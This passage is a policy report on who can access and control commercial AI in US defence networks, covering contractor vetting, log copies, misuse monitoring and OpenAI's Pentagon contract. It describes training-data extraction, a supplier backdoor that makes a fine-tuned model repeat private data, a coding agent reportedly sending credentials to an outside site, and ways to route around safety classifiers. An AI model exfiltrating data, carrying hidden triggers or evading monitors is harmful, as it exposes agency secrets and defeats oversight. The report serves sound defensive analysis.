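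Microsoft chose escorts largely because of cost. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft programme manager who dealt with federal officials, told ProPublica that the Defense Department had raised the idea of hiring US citizens to maintain its cloud. Crowley considered this too expensive and called escorts "the path of least resistance". He told officials that they also could not be sure that only citizens had written the software they bought from other suppliers. That is a fair point about software in general, but a buyer can test a finished product before installing it, whereas an escorted engineer sends commands into a running system full of data.

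Several people had warned Microsoft, including a former employee who worked on its cybersecurity strategy and a project manager at Lockheed Martin, the contractor that recruited the first escorts. Tom Schiller, who had briefly worked for Insight Global, reported the matter to a Defense Department hotline and to members of Congress in 2024. DISA's inspector general interviewed Schiller under oath, then closed the case and referred it to DISA's management. When ProPublica asked about escorts a year later, DISA's spokesman at first could not find anyone there who had heard of them.

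### What the security plan left out

Microsoft maintained that it had told the government. Cloud companies must submit a system security plan describing how they protect federal data, and officials decide whether it is good enough. ProPublica obtained the plan that Microsoft sent to DISA on 28 February 2025.

Microsoft's 125-page plan describes the escorts about two-thirds of the way through, in a few paragraphs under the heading "Escorted Access". Under the plan, an operator who has passed background screening escorts any unscreened person who asks for access. The plan does not disclose that the unscreened personnel included foreigners working abroad, and it never mentions China. It also omits that the escorts might work for a staffing company rather than Microsoft.

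An official could read those paragraphs and assume they referred to an American engineer whose paperwork was still pending. John Sherman, the Department's chief information officer under President Biden, had never heard of the scheme and described it as a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". His comment reasonably puts part of the fault on the buyer, since DISA reviewed and accepted the plan.

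The outside check also failed. The government relies on independent assessors to examine cloud companies, but the companies choose and pay them. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had demonstrated the escort process to its assessor, Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee said that the company was "paying for the outcome you want", which Kratos vehemently denied. Kratos said its job was to determine whether companies document their security controls accurately, but did not say whether Microsoft had done so. An assessor can confirm that escorts accompany every unscreened engineer and still miss where those engineers are located, which matters more.

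### The rules after July 2025

Microsoft announced in July 2025, within days of the first report, that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud, but it would not say who would replace them or whether it would keep using escorts. ProPublica then found that staff in China had also worked on the cloud systems of other departments, including parts of Justice, Treasury and Commerce, and Microsoft indicated that it would end that practice too. Amazon and Oracle told ProPublica that they did not use staff in China to support federal customers. Google said that it had no escort programme and that staff on its sensitive systems met the government's rules on location, citizenship and clearance.

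Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the Department's systems. But in August the Department told ProPublica that it might still accept escorted foreign engineers for infrastructure support, depending on their country, if they could view a system but had no "hands-on" control. Later that month, ProPublica reported, Hegseth announced a "letter of concern" to Microsoft, an outside audit of the escort programme and an investigation into whether the engineers in China had put anything into the code. A letter of concern is a warning, less serious than a "cure notice", which can lead to the loss of a contract. Hegseth conceded that Microsoft had designed the programme "to comply with contracting rules".

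DISA changed those rules in September 2025. According to ProPublica, the new rules allowed foreign workers only from "non-adversarial countries" and required their escorts to be technically qualified in the particular code or system. Companies also had to log each escort's and engineer's identity and country of origin, the commands run and the settings changed. The requirement for qualified escorts dealt most directly with the weakness ProPublica had found, but it was also the hardest to meet, because an escort who understands the system could often do the repair alone.

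Congress turned the ban on China-based staff into law in December 2025, in the annual defence policy act. Reports differ on whom it covers. Dudley and Burke's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (2025) describes a ban on anyone based in China or another adversary country, and Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) also refers to people physically located in certain nations. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a summary for contractors, describes a ban on citizens of those countries.

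The difference would matter to AI companies. Under DISA's citizenship rule, a Chinese citizen who has permanent residence and works for a developer in California can have access to an IL5 system. That person would lose access under a ban by citizenship but not under a ban by location. Two of the three accounts, including that of the newsroom whose reporting prompted the law, support the reading by location, but a company with Chinese staff on military work would want a lawyer's opinion.

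According to GovWin IQ, the ban covers direct and indirect access, and receiving information, even if a US citizen supervises the person. That rules out the arrangement Microsoft had used, at least for the adversary countries. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025), a proposed House amendment, shows how broadly "receiving information" might be read. It would have included system configurations, performance figures and access logs, which an engineer sees in a "view-only" session. The proposal's wording does not settle the meaning of the final act.

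DISA tightened its guide again on 30 June 2026. InfusionPoints reports that the new version treats all cloud company staff with system access as administrators, whatever their job title, and makes the Tier 3 investigation the minimum from IL4 to IL6. Escorting is still allowed for people such as cleaners and delivery workers who enter a building but have no electronic access. Anyone who connects remotely, runs commands or gives technical support must now meet the personnel rules, even if escorted.

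If InfusionPoints reads the text correctly, the change applies to AI developers as well as cloud hosts. According to its guide, the rule may cover vendors, on-call staff and people who only monitor a system. An OpenAI employee who reviewed classifier alerts from inside GenAI.mil's environment would then need a Tier 3 investigation, even if they could not change any settings. The rule probably did not apply in full at once, because companies can record staff who fall short in a remediation plan and the government's authorising official can approve interim access for them. InfusionPoints wants a longer phase-in, which would suit its clients, but its point about delays is sound because the government both sets the requirement and carries out the investigations.

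Even proper vetting cannot rule out betrayal. Snowden had a top secret clearance, as did most of the Americans who have betrayed secrets from inside the intelligence agencies. The Department seems to recognise this. GovWin IQ's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors* describes a memo that orders a review of cloud providers' insider-threat programmes, which look for warning signs among people who have already passed vetting.

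### People with two roles

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The Army wanted their advice on adopting technology. They were to serve about 120 hours a year and keep their civilian jobs.

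An embedded engineer works for the supplier, and the agency deals with them through a contract, whereas a reserve officer belongs to the chain of command and is subject to military law while on duty. The officer may learn of the Army's plans before any supplier does, then return to a company that could use the information. Army officials said the four officers would not share information with their companies or work on projects that could benefit them financially.

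Federal law supports part of that promise. Under 18 U.S.C. 208, a government employee commits a crime by taking part officially in a particular matter that affects the employee's own financial interests or those of an outside employer, unless a waiver or exemption applies. This clearly covers a contract between the Army and OpenAI if the officer works for OpenAI or owns its shares. The law restricts general advice much less. An officer who recommends that the Army buy more commercial AI and build less of its own might help the whole industry without dealing with any particular contract. The Defense Department published OpenAI's $200 million award three days after Weil took the oath. No published evidence connects the two events, but the timing shows why a promise to stay out of such matters should be backed by a record of which meetings each officer attended.

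However well vetted their staff are, companies may not perform "inherently governmental" functions, which US law reserves for public officials. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines these as functions "so intimately related to the public interest" that government employees must perform them. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long listed commanding military forces, directing intelligence operations, setting agency policy and supervising federal employees among them. Contractors may gather information, give advice and prepare options.

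A member of Detachment 201 can perform functions reserved for officials when acting as an officer, because the commission makes that person an official. Forward-deployed engineers lack that status, so they may install the software that ranks possible targets and explain to an officer why one ranks first, but they may not order the strike.

The harder cases lie between advising and deciding. In 2011 guidance, the White House budget office warned agencies against contractor work so extensive, or so close to the final product, that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision. An engineer who sets the confidence score above which a target appears on a list has made a choice that the officer may never notice. If the officer then approves the list without the time or knowledge to question it, the approval resembles the escort pasting in a command.

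The Federal Acquisition Regulation does not automatically govern the Department's 2025 AI awards, but the Department's own staffing policy still reserves inherently governmental work for military personnel and civilian officials. How well that policy works in practice depends on whether the agency employs enough people who understand the system and can tell when a supplier's engineer has in effect made a decision for them.

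## What company staff can see

Clearance and citizenship rules determine who may work on a military system. What those people can read depends on where the system stores copies of its users' work, and a single question to a chatbot can create six or more copies.

Answering a question does not change the model's weights, so ordinary use leaves no copy in the model and passes nothing through the weights from one user to the next. Copies build up in the software and machines around the model.

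### One request on a classified network

Suppose an analyst at a regional military headquarters wants a summary of twelve intelligence reports about ships leaving a port, and types the request into an integrator's software, such as Palantir's Maven. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, said that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models and that Maven's users were now trying newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

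The software checks which reports the analyst may open, fetches them from the agency's database and attaches them to the question. The question and the attached reports together form the prompt. The software usually saves the prompt and the answer so the analyst can come back to the conversation. This application log may therefore contain all twelve reports as well as the one line the analyst typed.

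The prompt then travels, encrypted, to the cloud host's servers. The server must decrypt it before the model can process it, and an administrator with enough rights could read it at that point. Some recent chips can reduce this risk by hiding their working memory from the host's administrators. The host may also hold uploaded files and backups of the application's database in cloud storage, so a conversation that a user deletes may remain in a backup.

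A classifier may check the prompt before the model processes it and the answer afterwards. It records at least a score. Engineers often want the text as well, because they can't tell from a score alone whether an alarm was correct. A classifier log that includes text holds a small collection of the most sensitive requests.

Faults create extra copies of agency data. If a server crashes while summarizing an intelligence report, the error report may include part of the document from the server's memory. If the analyst dislikes the answer, they may send a support ticket with a screenshot. Engineers need these records to fix problems, so they tend to share them more widely than ordinary logs, and a promise about "prompts" may not cover them. On a classified network, someone has to remove the secret parts of a ticket before it can go to uncleared developers.

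Weeks later the agency may add the exchange to a fine-tuning set or to an evaluation set, a collection of questions with approved answers that testers use to compare versions of a model. People make these copies on purpose and may keep them for years.

The table gives the usual position on who could read each copy. Contracts can change it.

| Copy | Developer's own servers | Government region of a commercial cloud | Classified, disconnected region | Government hardware |
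|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application log | Developer's authorised staff and the agency's administrators | Whoever runs the application: agency, integrator or developer | Agency and the integrator's cleared staff | Agency or site contractor |
| Cloud storage and backups | Developer, and possibly the company it rents servers from | Cloud host's vetted administrators | Cloud host's cleared administrators | Agency or site contractor |
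| Classifier log | Developer | Developer or host, depending on the contract | Closed to Anthropic; OpenAI has not explained what its staff can read | Agency, if it runs a classifier at all |
| Crash report or support ticket | Developer | Host, and the developer if the host passes it on | Cleared staff on site; others get an edited version | Agency; the developer gets what the agency sends |
| Evaluation set | Agency, and the developer once the agency runs the test on its service | Agency and host, and the developer if the agency shares it | Agency and host | Agency or site contractor |
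| Fine-tuning set | Developer, which runs the training | Whoever runs the training | Cleared staff who run the training | Agency or site contractor |

Litigation has given the clearest view of a classified deployment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found that Anthropic could not view the Defense Department's prompts to Claude. Anthropic supplied the model to the Department or its main contractor. Cloud hosts and the Department then tested each new version, and Anthropic answered their feedback without running or supervising the tests. Anthropic had no technical route to the data, even though the Department had granted it a top secret company clearance after 18 months of vetting. A federal appeals court ruled against Anthropic in a parallel case in September 2026, according to Wilczynski, Farrell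 and Hefter (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. By then, however, the government had backed away in the California case from its claim that the company had a back door into deployed models.

Company staff can also learn about operations by talking to people. Michael complained in a court declaration that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a supplier of the Department's operational software, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Department that the company did not object to that use. An integrator's staff work beside the users and may hear things that a developer would never find in a log.

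A collection of prompts can be sensitive even when no single prompt is secret. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* cites research in which people often disclosed more to conversational agents than to other humans or to questionnaires. A month of one headquarters' questions could reveal what its commanders are worried about. Any company that holds such a collection is a target for spies and, in some countries, may face legal demands for it from its own government.

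### Checking for misuse without reading the work

A developer has to look at government work to check whether a government customer is keeping to the agreed limits on use. Anthropic's arrangement put confidentiality first. Its Claude Gov models came with a monitor that recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the company's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare "a purely contractual limit". When Amodei said he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the Iranian schoolchildren, Anthropic had no logs to check.

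OpenAI, by contrast, runs its own classifiers, but it has not explained what its cleared staff can read when a classifier flags something.

Company staff might need to read a good deal to check that an agency is keeping to its contract. OpenAI's agreement forbids "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons", including with personal data bought from commercial sources. An officer might upload a table of phone locations and ask which phones visited a certain address. The prompt would look the same whether the phones belonged to foreign smugglers or American protesters, so a classifier that had only the prompt could not tell the two apart. To find out, an OpenAI researcher would have to ask where the data came from and why the officer wanted the answer, and the Department could decline to answer on need-to-know grounds.

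Rare offences are also hard to find. Suppose a system receives a million requests a day, ten of which break the rules, and a classifier catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. Reviewers would face about 1,009 alarms a day, and about 1,000 of them would be legitimate government work. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises in any search for rare misuse in a large volume of traffic.

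Company staff can check compliance with some limits without reading prompts. The Department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, and staff could check that with just a list of accounts. When Microsoft reviewed an Israeli military customer in 2025, it relied on its own business records, not the customer's content.

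For the rest, a developer can use a classifier to block a request or prompt the user for a reason, without anyone at the company seeing the text. This keeps the work private, but nobody at the company learns which alarms were false, and the classifier might wrongly block a request in the middle of an operation. The Department has been unwilling to accept that risk from suppliers.

A developer might instead receive usage counts without the content of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of this kind that Anthropic built for its commercial service. A model summarises and groups conversations, and analysts see descriptions only of groups above a minimum size. This works well for tracking trends, but by design it hides a single grave case. On a military system even the counts could be sensitive, because a sudden rise in one headquarters' use might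 come just before an attack.

Review by cleared staff is the strongest check because a person can weigh context that a classifier lacks. But the executives who would have to decide whether to end the contract may not have the clearance to hear what the reviewer found.

The agency can also hold the logs itself, which keeps the data in government hands but leaves the agency checking its own conduct. A contract could strengthen this arrangement by letting an inspector general or a cleared outside auditor read the logs. It could also require the agency to send the developer a digital fingerprint of each day's log, which would expose later changes without revealing the contents. The best balance would probably combine automatic flags, logs held by the agency and an auditor neither side controls. The redacted section of OpenAI's contract may contain something similar.

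### Why a fine-tuned model can leak

An agency can delete a log. It is much harder to delete something that a model has learnt.

In training, a program shows the model a text and has it predict each next word. The penalty for each word is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct word, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. For most text, the model can improve by learning general patterns, such as grammar or the usual layout of a report. A six-digit map reference has no pattern to learn. A pure guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, for a penalty of about 20, and the model can reduce that only by storing the digits in its weights. Fine-tuning often runs through a small collection of documents several times, which gives the model repeated chances to memorise them.

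Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that outsiders can recover text from a model's training data. They generated a large amount of text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 came word for word from the training data. One contained a person's name, address and phone number. Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, got around Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and extracted more than 95 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel in near-verbatim form. That figure overstates the danger to a report that appears only once in training data, because a famous book appears many times, but it does show that a developer's filters are a poor guarantee against extraction.

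*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, by Zhang, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), is the most relevant experiment for a government that buys a model and then fine-tunes it. Acting as a dishonest supplier, the researchers trained a model before release to repeat questions from its later fine-tuning data whenever it received a certain instruction. After a customer fine-tuned the model on private data, they questioned it without seeing its weights and recovered up to 76.3 per cent of 5,000 private questions exactly, and 94.9 per cent under more favourable conditions. The attack needs a dishonest supplier and a way to question the finished model. On a disconnected network, only people on that network can question it, and they may include the supplier's own cleared engineers.

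Removing duplicate documents reduces the leak. Differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise to limit the influence of any one passage, reduces it further but makes the model less accurate. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem, Sim and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on court cases, emails and health reviews, and found that about 3 per cent of the personal details still leaked with differential privacy.

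The Defense Department was nevertheless discussing a plan in March 2026 to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which draws on MIT Technology Review's reporting, a copy of the model would be trained in an accredited data centre. The Department would first test the training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Company staff with clearances would see the classified data only in rare cases. The expected benefit, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, is better answers about situations whose precedents are not public.

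The plan deals sensibly with what engineers see during training, but controlling what later users see is harder. A model trained on a thousand files cannot restrict access to each one by need to know, as a database can, so it might repeat part of a file to a user who is not allowed to open it. An agency can avoid this by leaving the weights unchanged and fetching documents when a user asks, as in the analyst's request, so that the database still checks permission every time. Fine-tuning makes most sense for skills that do not depend on particular secrets, such as reading military abbreviations, and on data that every user of the model may see.

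### Who owns the result

Under the March 2026 plan, the Department would keep ownership of the data. It is less clear who would own the fine-tuned weights, because the developer made the original weights and normally licenses them rather than selling them, but the changes come from the agency's records. The developer cannot remove the fine-tuned weights from a classified site, because they may contain secrets and the site has to guard them as closely as the data, and the agency can move them to another host only if the licence allows it.

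Engineers can sometimes store the changes from fine-tuning in a small separate file, called an adapter, which the agency could own while the developer keeps the rest of the model. But an adapter works only with the model it was trained for. By September 2026 the Department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, by Michael's estimate, and any fine-tuning of Claude would have been useless to the replacements. An agency can take its training data and evaluation sets to a new supplier, so clear ownership of those is probably worth more than a share in old weights.

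Federal rules address training more than ownership. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to write AI contracts that permanently bar suppliers from using non-public agency data, or results produced from it, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The ban doesn't cover models that only the government uses. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, including the classified networks where a leak would do the most harm.

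Defence cloud contracts have a stricter standard clause, DFARS 252.239-7010, which bars a supplier from accessing, using or disclosing government data unless the contract authorises it. The clause also covers data that the supplier generates while handling government data, which would seem to include usage records, and lets the supplier use that data only to run the service. It does not automatically apply to other transaction agreements such as the 2025 AI awards, where the two sides have to write their own version.

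In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the civilian government, published a draft clause that would bar suppliers from training or improving their own models on government data and give the government ownership of custom work.

### What the 2025 contracts let companies receive

The companies also learn about the Department without reading anyone's prompts. The Intercept found that all four 2025 agreements contain an information-sharing provision that lets Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI receive test datasets built around military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the Department's plans and strategies for adopting AI.

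Developers need some of this, since an engineer who has never seen a military logistics report will struggle to build a tool that summarises one. But the contracts define the purpose broadly. The briefings may "inform development / release of technologies", and the agreements refer to future "iterative refinement of frontier AI models". Those models could be a special military version or the ones that the companies sell to everyone. A ban on training with the Department's data would not stop a product manager from using what they remember from a briefing.

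Test datasets lose value when the company under test has seen them. A developer can train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score will then overstate how well it performs on new work. The Department would be wise to keep a second test set that no supplier sees. Its evaluation of Claude came closer to this, since Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests.

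A company that knows the Department's plans for AI adoption can prepare its bid before competitors hear of the need. Ordinary procurement has rules against such conflicts of interest, but they do not automatically apply to a negotiated agreement. Giving all four companies the same access limits the advantage any one gains over the others, but it still leaves smaller rivals behind.

### An outside agent on a Pentagon network

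All these arrangements assume that the data follows an approved route. In October 2026, Vittoria Elliott of the magazine WIRED, citing unnamed sources, reported a case in which it had not. A contractor for the consulting firm Accenture reportedly connected a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which then ran on a Defense Department network for two months (Constantin, 2026, *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*).

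The system held controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material that officials must review before release, and several intelligence agencies used it. It ran on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, which is heavily secured but connects to the internet. According to one source, the contractor gave the agent their own login details so it could write code and set up cloud servers. This gave the agent administrator rights and let it bypass the normal login controls. While using the internet for its tasks, the agent appears to have sent credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. WIRED did not name the site, but reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had flagged it as high risk because a flaw there could let hackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials.

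Accenture denies wrongdoing. It told WIRED that a thorough, independent investigation had found the allegations "to be without merit", but did not say who conducted it. The Defense Department declined to discuss its networks. Contractors must report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, and WIRED's anonymous sources say Accenture at first did not report this one. The public evidence consists of their detailed account and Accenture's denial, and even their account leaves it unclear what the website received and whether anyone used it.

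If the account is right, Anthropic may also have received some of the material. Claude Code sends the files and commands it is working with to a model on remote servers, which are normally Anthropic's when the user has a personal account. Anthropic could therefore have held passwords to an unclassified network under the terms it offers to any customer, even though it could not see any prompts on the classified networks. Its 2025 terms for personal accounts let it keep data for up to five years if the user allowed training on it, and for 30 days otherwise. Nobody has reported which setting the contractor used.

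One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account on a home computer achieved as much as four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents. Better official tools would reduce the temptation to use unapproved ones. Network controls would still have to catch the remaining cases, but an agent that uses a person's login is hard to spot because the logs record its actions under that person's name. An agency can give each approved agent its own identity and narrow rights, and block connections to unapproved sites.

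## Who decides how the model behaves

Even when an agency's data stays inside an approved network, other people have chosen how the model will respond to it. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help rank targets for drone strikes, ChatGPT declined. A military planner may need that help, and whether the planner gets it depends on the AI developer, the cloud host, the integrator and the agency. Each can often change its part of the system without telling the others.

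### Six points of control

If a weapons inspector on a classified network uploads a list of chemicals from a captured warehouse and asks an AI model whether they could be used to make a nerve agent, the model's answer depends on six things.

The first is training. After a model has learnt from general text, the developer trains it on examples of good and bad answers. Most refusals come from this stage. Developers train public models to be cautious with questions about nerve agents because the person asking might be planning an attack. Only the developer can change this training, and it may do so with every new version. To spot a change, an agency has to ask each version the same set of questions and compare the answers.

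The developer can also fine-tune a version for government. Anthropic advertised that its Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". An ordinary model may treat a document marked secret as a leak, which makes it useless to people who work with such documents. An agency or integrator can fine-tune a model itself if the licence and the hosting arrangement allow it. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Defense Department needs intellectual property rights from its contractors before it can modify and upgrade AI systems. A developer might never learn of fine-tuning done on a disconnected network. Fine-tuning can also unintentionally weaken other refusals, so whoever does it should retest the whole model.

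Standing instructions, often called a system prompt, are text that the software places before every user's question. The inspector's system might include an instruction to treat users as cleared specialists who need full technical answers. An administrator can rewrite these instructions in minutes, without retraining the model. The developer, the integrator and the agency may each add their own. Users normally see none of them, and a developer without access to the system will not see what the integrator and the agency added.

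A classifier can block the inspector's question even if the model would have answered it. Whoever runs the classifier can change the score at which it blocks, replace it or switch it off. The inspector would notice that the question was blocked but might not know whether the model or the classifier blocked it, or which company to complain to.

The integrator's software controls which model receives the question, which documents go with it and what appears on the screen. In 2025 the War Department supplied models to much of its workforce through integrators' platforms such as Maven Smart System and Ask Sage. An integrator could send the inspector's question to a second model if the first one declines. It could also break a long job into small steps that a classifier would not flag. Programmers often split up jobs to get better answers, so they can defeat a safeguard unintentionally.

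The contract's use rules bind people and do not directly affect the software. Both sides must sign any amendment to the rules, so both will know of a change, but the developer may see no trace of a breach.

| Point of control | Who can usually change it | Would the other side notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | The agency would, if it tests each new version |
| Fine-tuning for government | Developer; also the agency or integrator if the licence and hosting allow | The agency would by testing; the developer might never know |
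| Standing instructions | Developer, integrator and agency, each for its own layer | Seldom, unless they share the text |
| Classifiers | Whoever runs them | Users may see more or fewer blocked requests, without knowing why |
| Integrator's software | Integrator, usually at the agency's direction | The developer sees at most the requests that reach its model |
| Use rules in the contract | Both sides together | Both know of a change; the developer may miss a breach |

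Agencies can ask suppliers about most of these settings. In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to request four things whenever they buy a language model: the acceptable use policy, a summary document on the model or its data, user guides and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask about the developer's standing instructions, the kinds of output its filters restrict, and any classifiers or fine-tuning that an intermediary has added. OMB advised against demanding the model's weights. It acknowledged that an agency buying through an intermediary depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to follow the memo there as far as they can.

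The memo carries out President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI", which requires models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The government therefore already uses contracts to demand certain behaviour from models. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the Defense Department issued templates in October 2026 for choosing requirements for suppliers, writing them into calls for bids and enforcing them in contracts. Lawfare criticised the budget office for letting suppliers evaluate their own performance. The criticism is fair, since a supplier's own summary will omit any fault that the supplier missed or does not want to disclose.

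### OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a deal with the Pentagon for classified networks on 27 February 2026. Hours earlier, he had publicly backed Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed".

According to the account OpenAI published the next day, it keeps most of the technical control. It runs the safety stack and the classifiers, with its cleared safety researchers involved. OpenAI promised not to supply a "guardrails off" model or one without safety training, and said it was unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. It also criticised other, unnamed AI labs for reducing their guardrails and relying mainly on usage policies.

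The contract lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. This could clash with OpenAI's control of the classifiers. If a classifier blocked a lawful request, OpenAI could cite its "full discretion" over the safety stack, and the Department could reply that it had bought a system for every lawful purpose. OpenAI published the clauses on purposes, weapons and surveillance word for word, but described its discretion only in its own words. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the contract grants that discretion, which OpenAI could defend much more easily if it were written there.

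The limit on weapons also depends on other rules, because it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control, the clause adds nothing. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* observed that Altman's promise of human responsibility stayed close to this policy and stopped short of the ban Anthropic had wanted.

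The Department can rewrite its own directives. OpenAI says this would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing. But Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Nolan that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the policies from changing. The published text only partly supports OpenAI's claim. The sentence on testing autonomous systems cites the directive dated 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control gives no date. If a general clause freezes all the rules, OpenAI has not published it.

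### The March renegotiation

Much of the criticism concerned data about Americans. Jain pointed out that government bodies can legally buy large sets of personal data from brokers, and that analyzing them with AI could amount to mass surveillance. A contract that allows every lawful purpose would seem to permit this.

On 2 March OpenAI announced extra wording that bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also extends the ban on "deliberate" tracking to personal data that the Department buys. This was a real improvement because it addressed Jain's concern about purchased data.

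Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, argued that the words "intentionally" and "deliberately" could undo much of the deal's limit on surveillance of Americans. When the government buys a large set of data, officials usually describe the Americans in it as incidental. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 per cent of them were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans without, on this reading, deliberately tracking anyone. The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, so searching data it already holds does not count.

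The same update excluded the Department's intelligence agencies. OpenAI wrote that serving them would need a new agreement, but according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Altman said it would take "a follow-on modification" of the contract, which sounds easier. Laperruque asked whether an intelligence agency could get around the exclusion by having another part of the Department run a task for it, or by working in a joint task force. A list of accounts would not show who had requested the work.

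The Department accepted these limits within hours of rejecting similar ones from Anthropic, which had wanted to bar mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The most likely reason is that OpenAI tied its limits to existing law and policy, which the Department already had to obey, while Anthropic wanted bans that would hold even for lawful uses. OpenAI's classifiers could still make its limits stricter in practice, but the Department could sign the deal without conceding that a supplier may forbid legal uses.

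### Engineers at the commands, and a blacked-out section

The 27 February version of the contract, which The Intercept reported in September 2026, lets OpenAI's forward-deployed engineers go to "warfighting support settings", which include combatant commands and the headquarters of a theatre of war, among other places.

An engineer at a headquarters can affect a model's behaviour in ways that no contract lists. Helping people use a model typically means writing its standing instructions, connecting it to databases and finding out why it refused something. If an inspector complains that the model will not discuss chemicals, the engineer may rewrite the instructions so that it does.

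OpenAI also presents these engineers as a safeguard, and cites them as one reason it is confident that its models will not power autonomous weapons. But an engineer whose job is to make the system useful to a command depends on that command's goodwill, and will find it hard to report its staff for misuse. The cleared safety researchers are better placed to do that, if they can see enough. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, saw the engineers' closeness to the Department as a reason to doubt the companies' limits. She said the terms had engineers "working in lockstep" with the Department on surveillance, targeting and killing, and pointed out that the companies had signed up to work on "autonomous systems". That phrase can also cover unarmed drones, so it does not prove that they agreed to build weapons.

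In the same version, the "System Oversight" section is blacked out, and its heading does not show who oversees whom. The section might give OpenAI the right to monitor the Department's use, the Department the right to inspect OpenAI's safeguards, or both. The released xAI and Google papers have no such section, but they do not cover classified networks, where one would most likely appear.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

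P00003, one of the released papers, updates OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract. Its deliverables include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which P00003 defines as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

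OpenAI denies accepting the clause. Its spokesman Nate Evans told The Intercept that the paper seemed to be an early draft from the Department, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the Department had agreed to remove it. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft.

The government's account changed several times. When The Intercept asked whether the paper was part of the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer asked the publication to disregard the confirmation because the Defense Department needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the Defense Department's technology chief, then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He thought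 the paper might be a draft but was not sure. He promised a full explanation and later stopped replying. Days afterwards, the lawyer said the paper was not the final version and the correct one would follow, without giving a date. Jacob Bliss, a Defense Department spokesman, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

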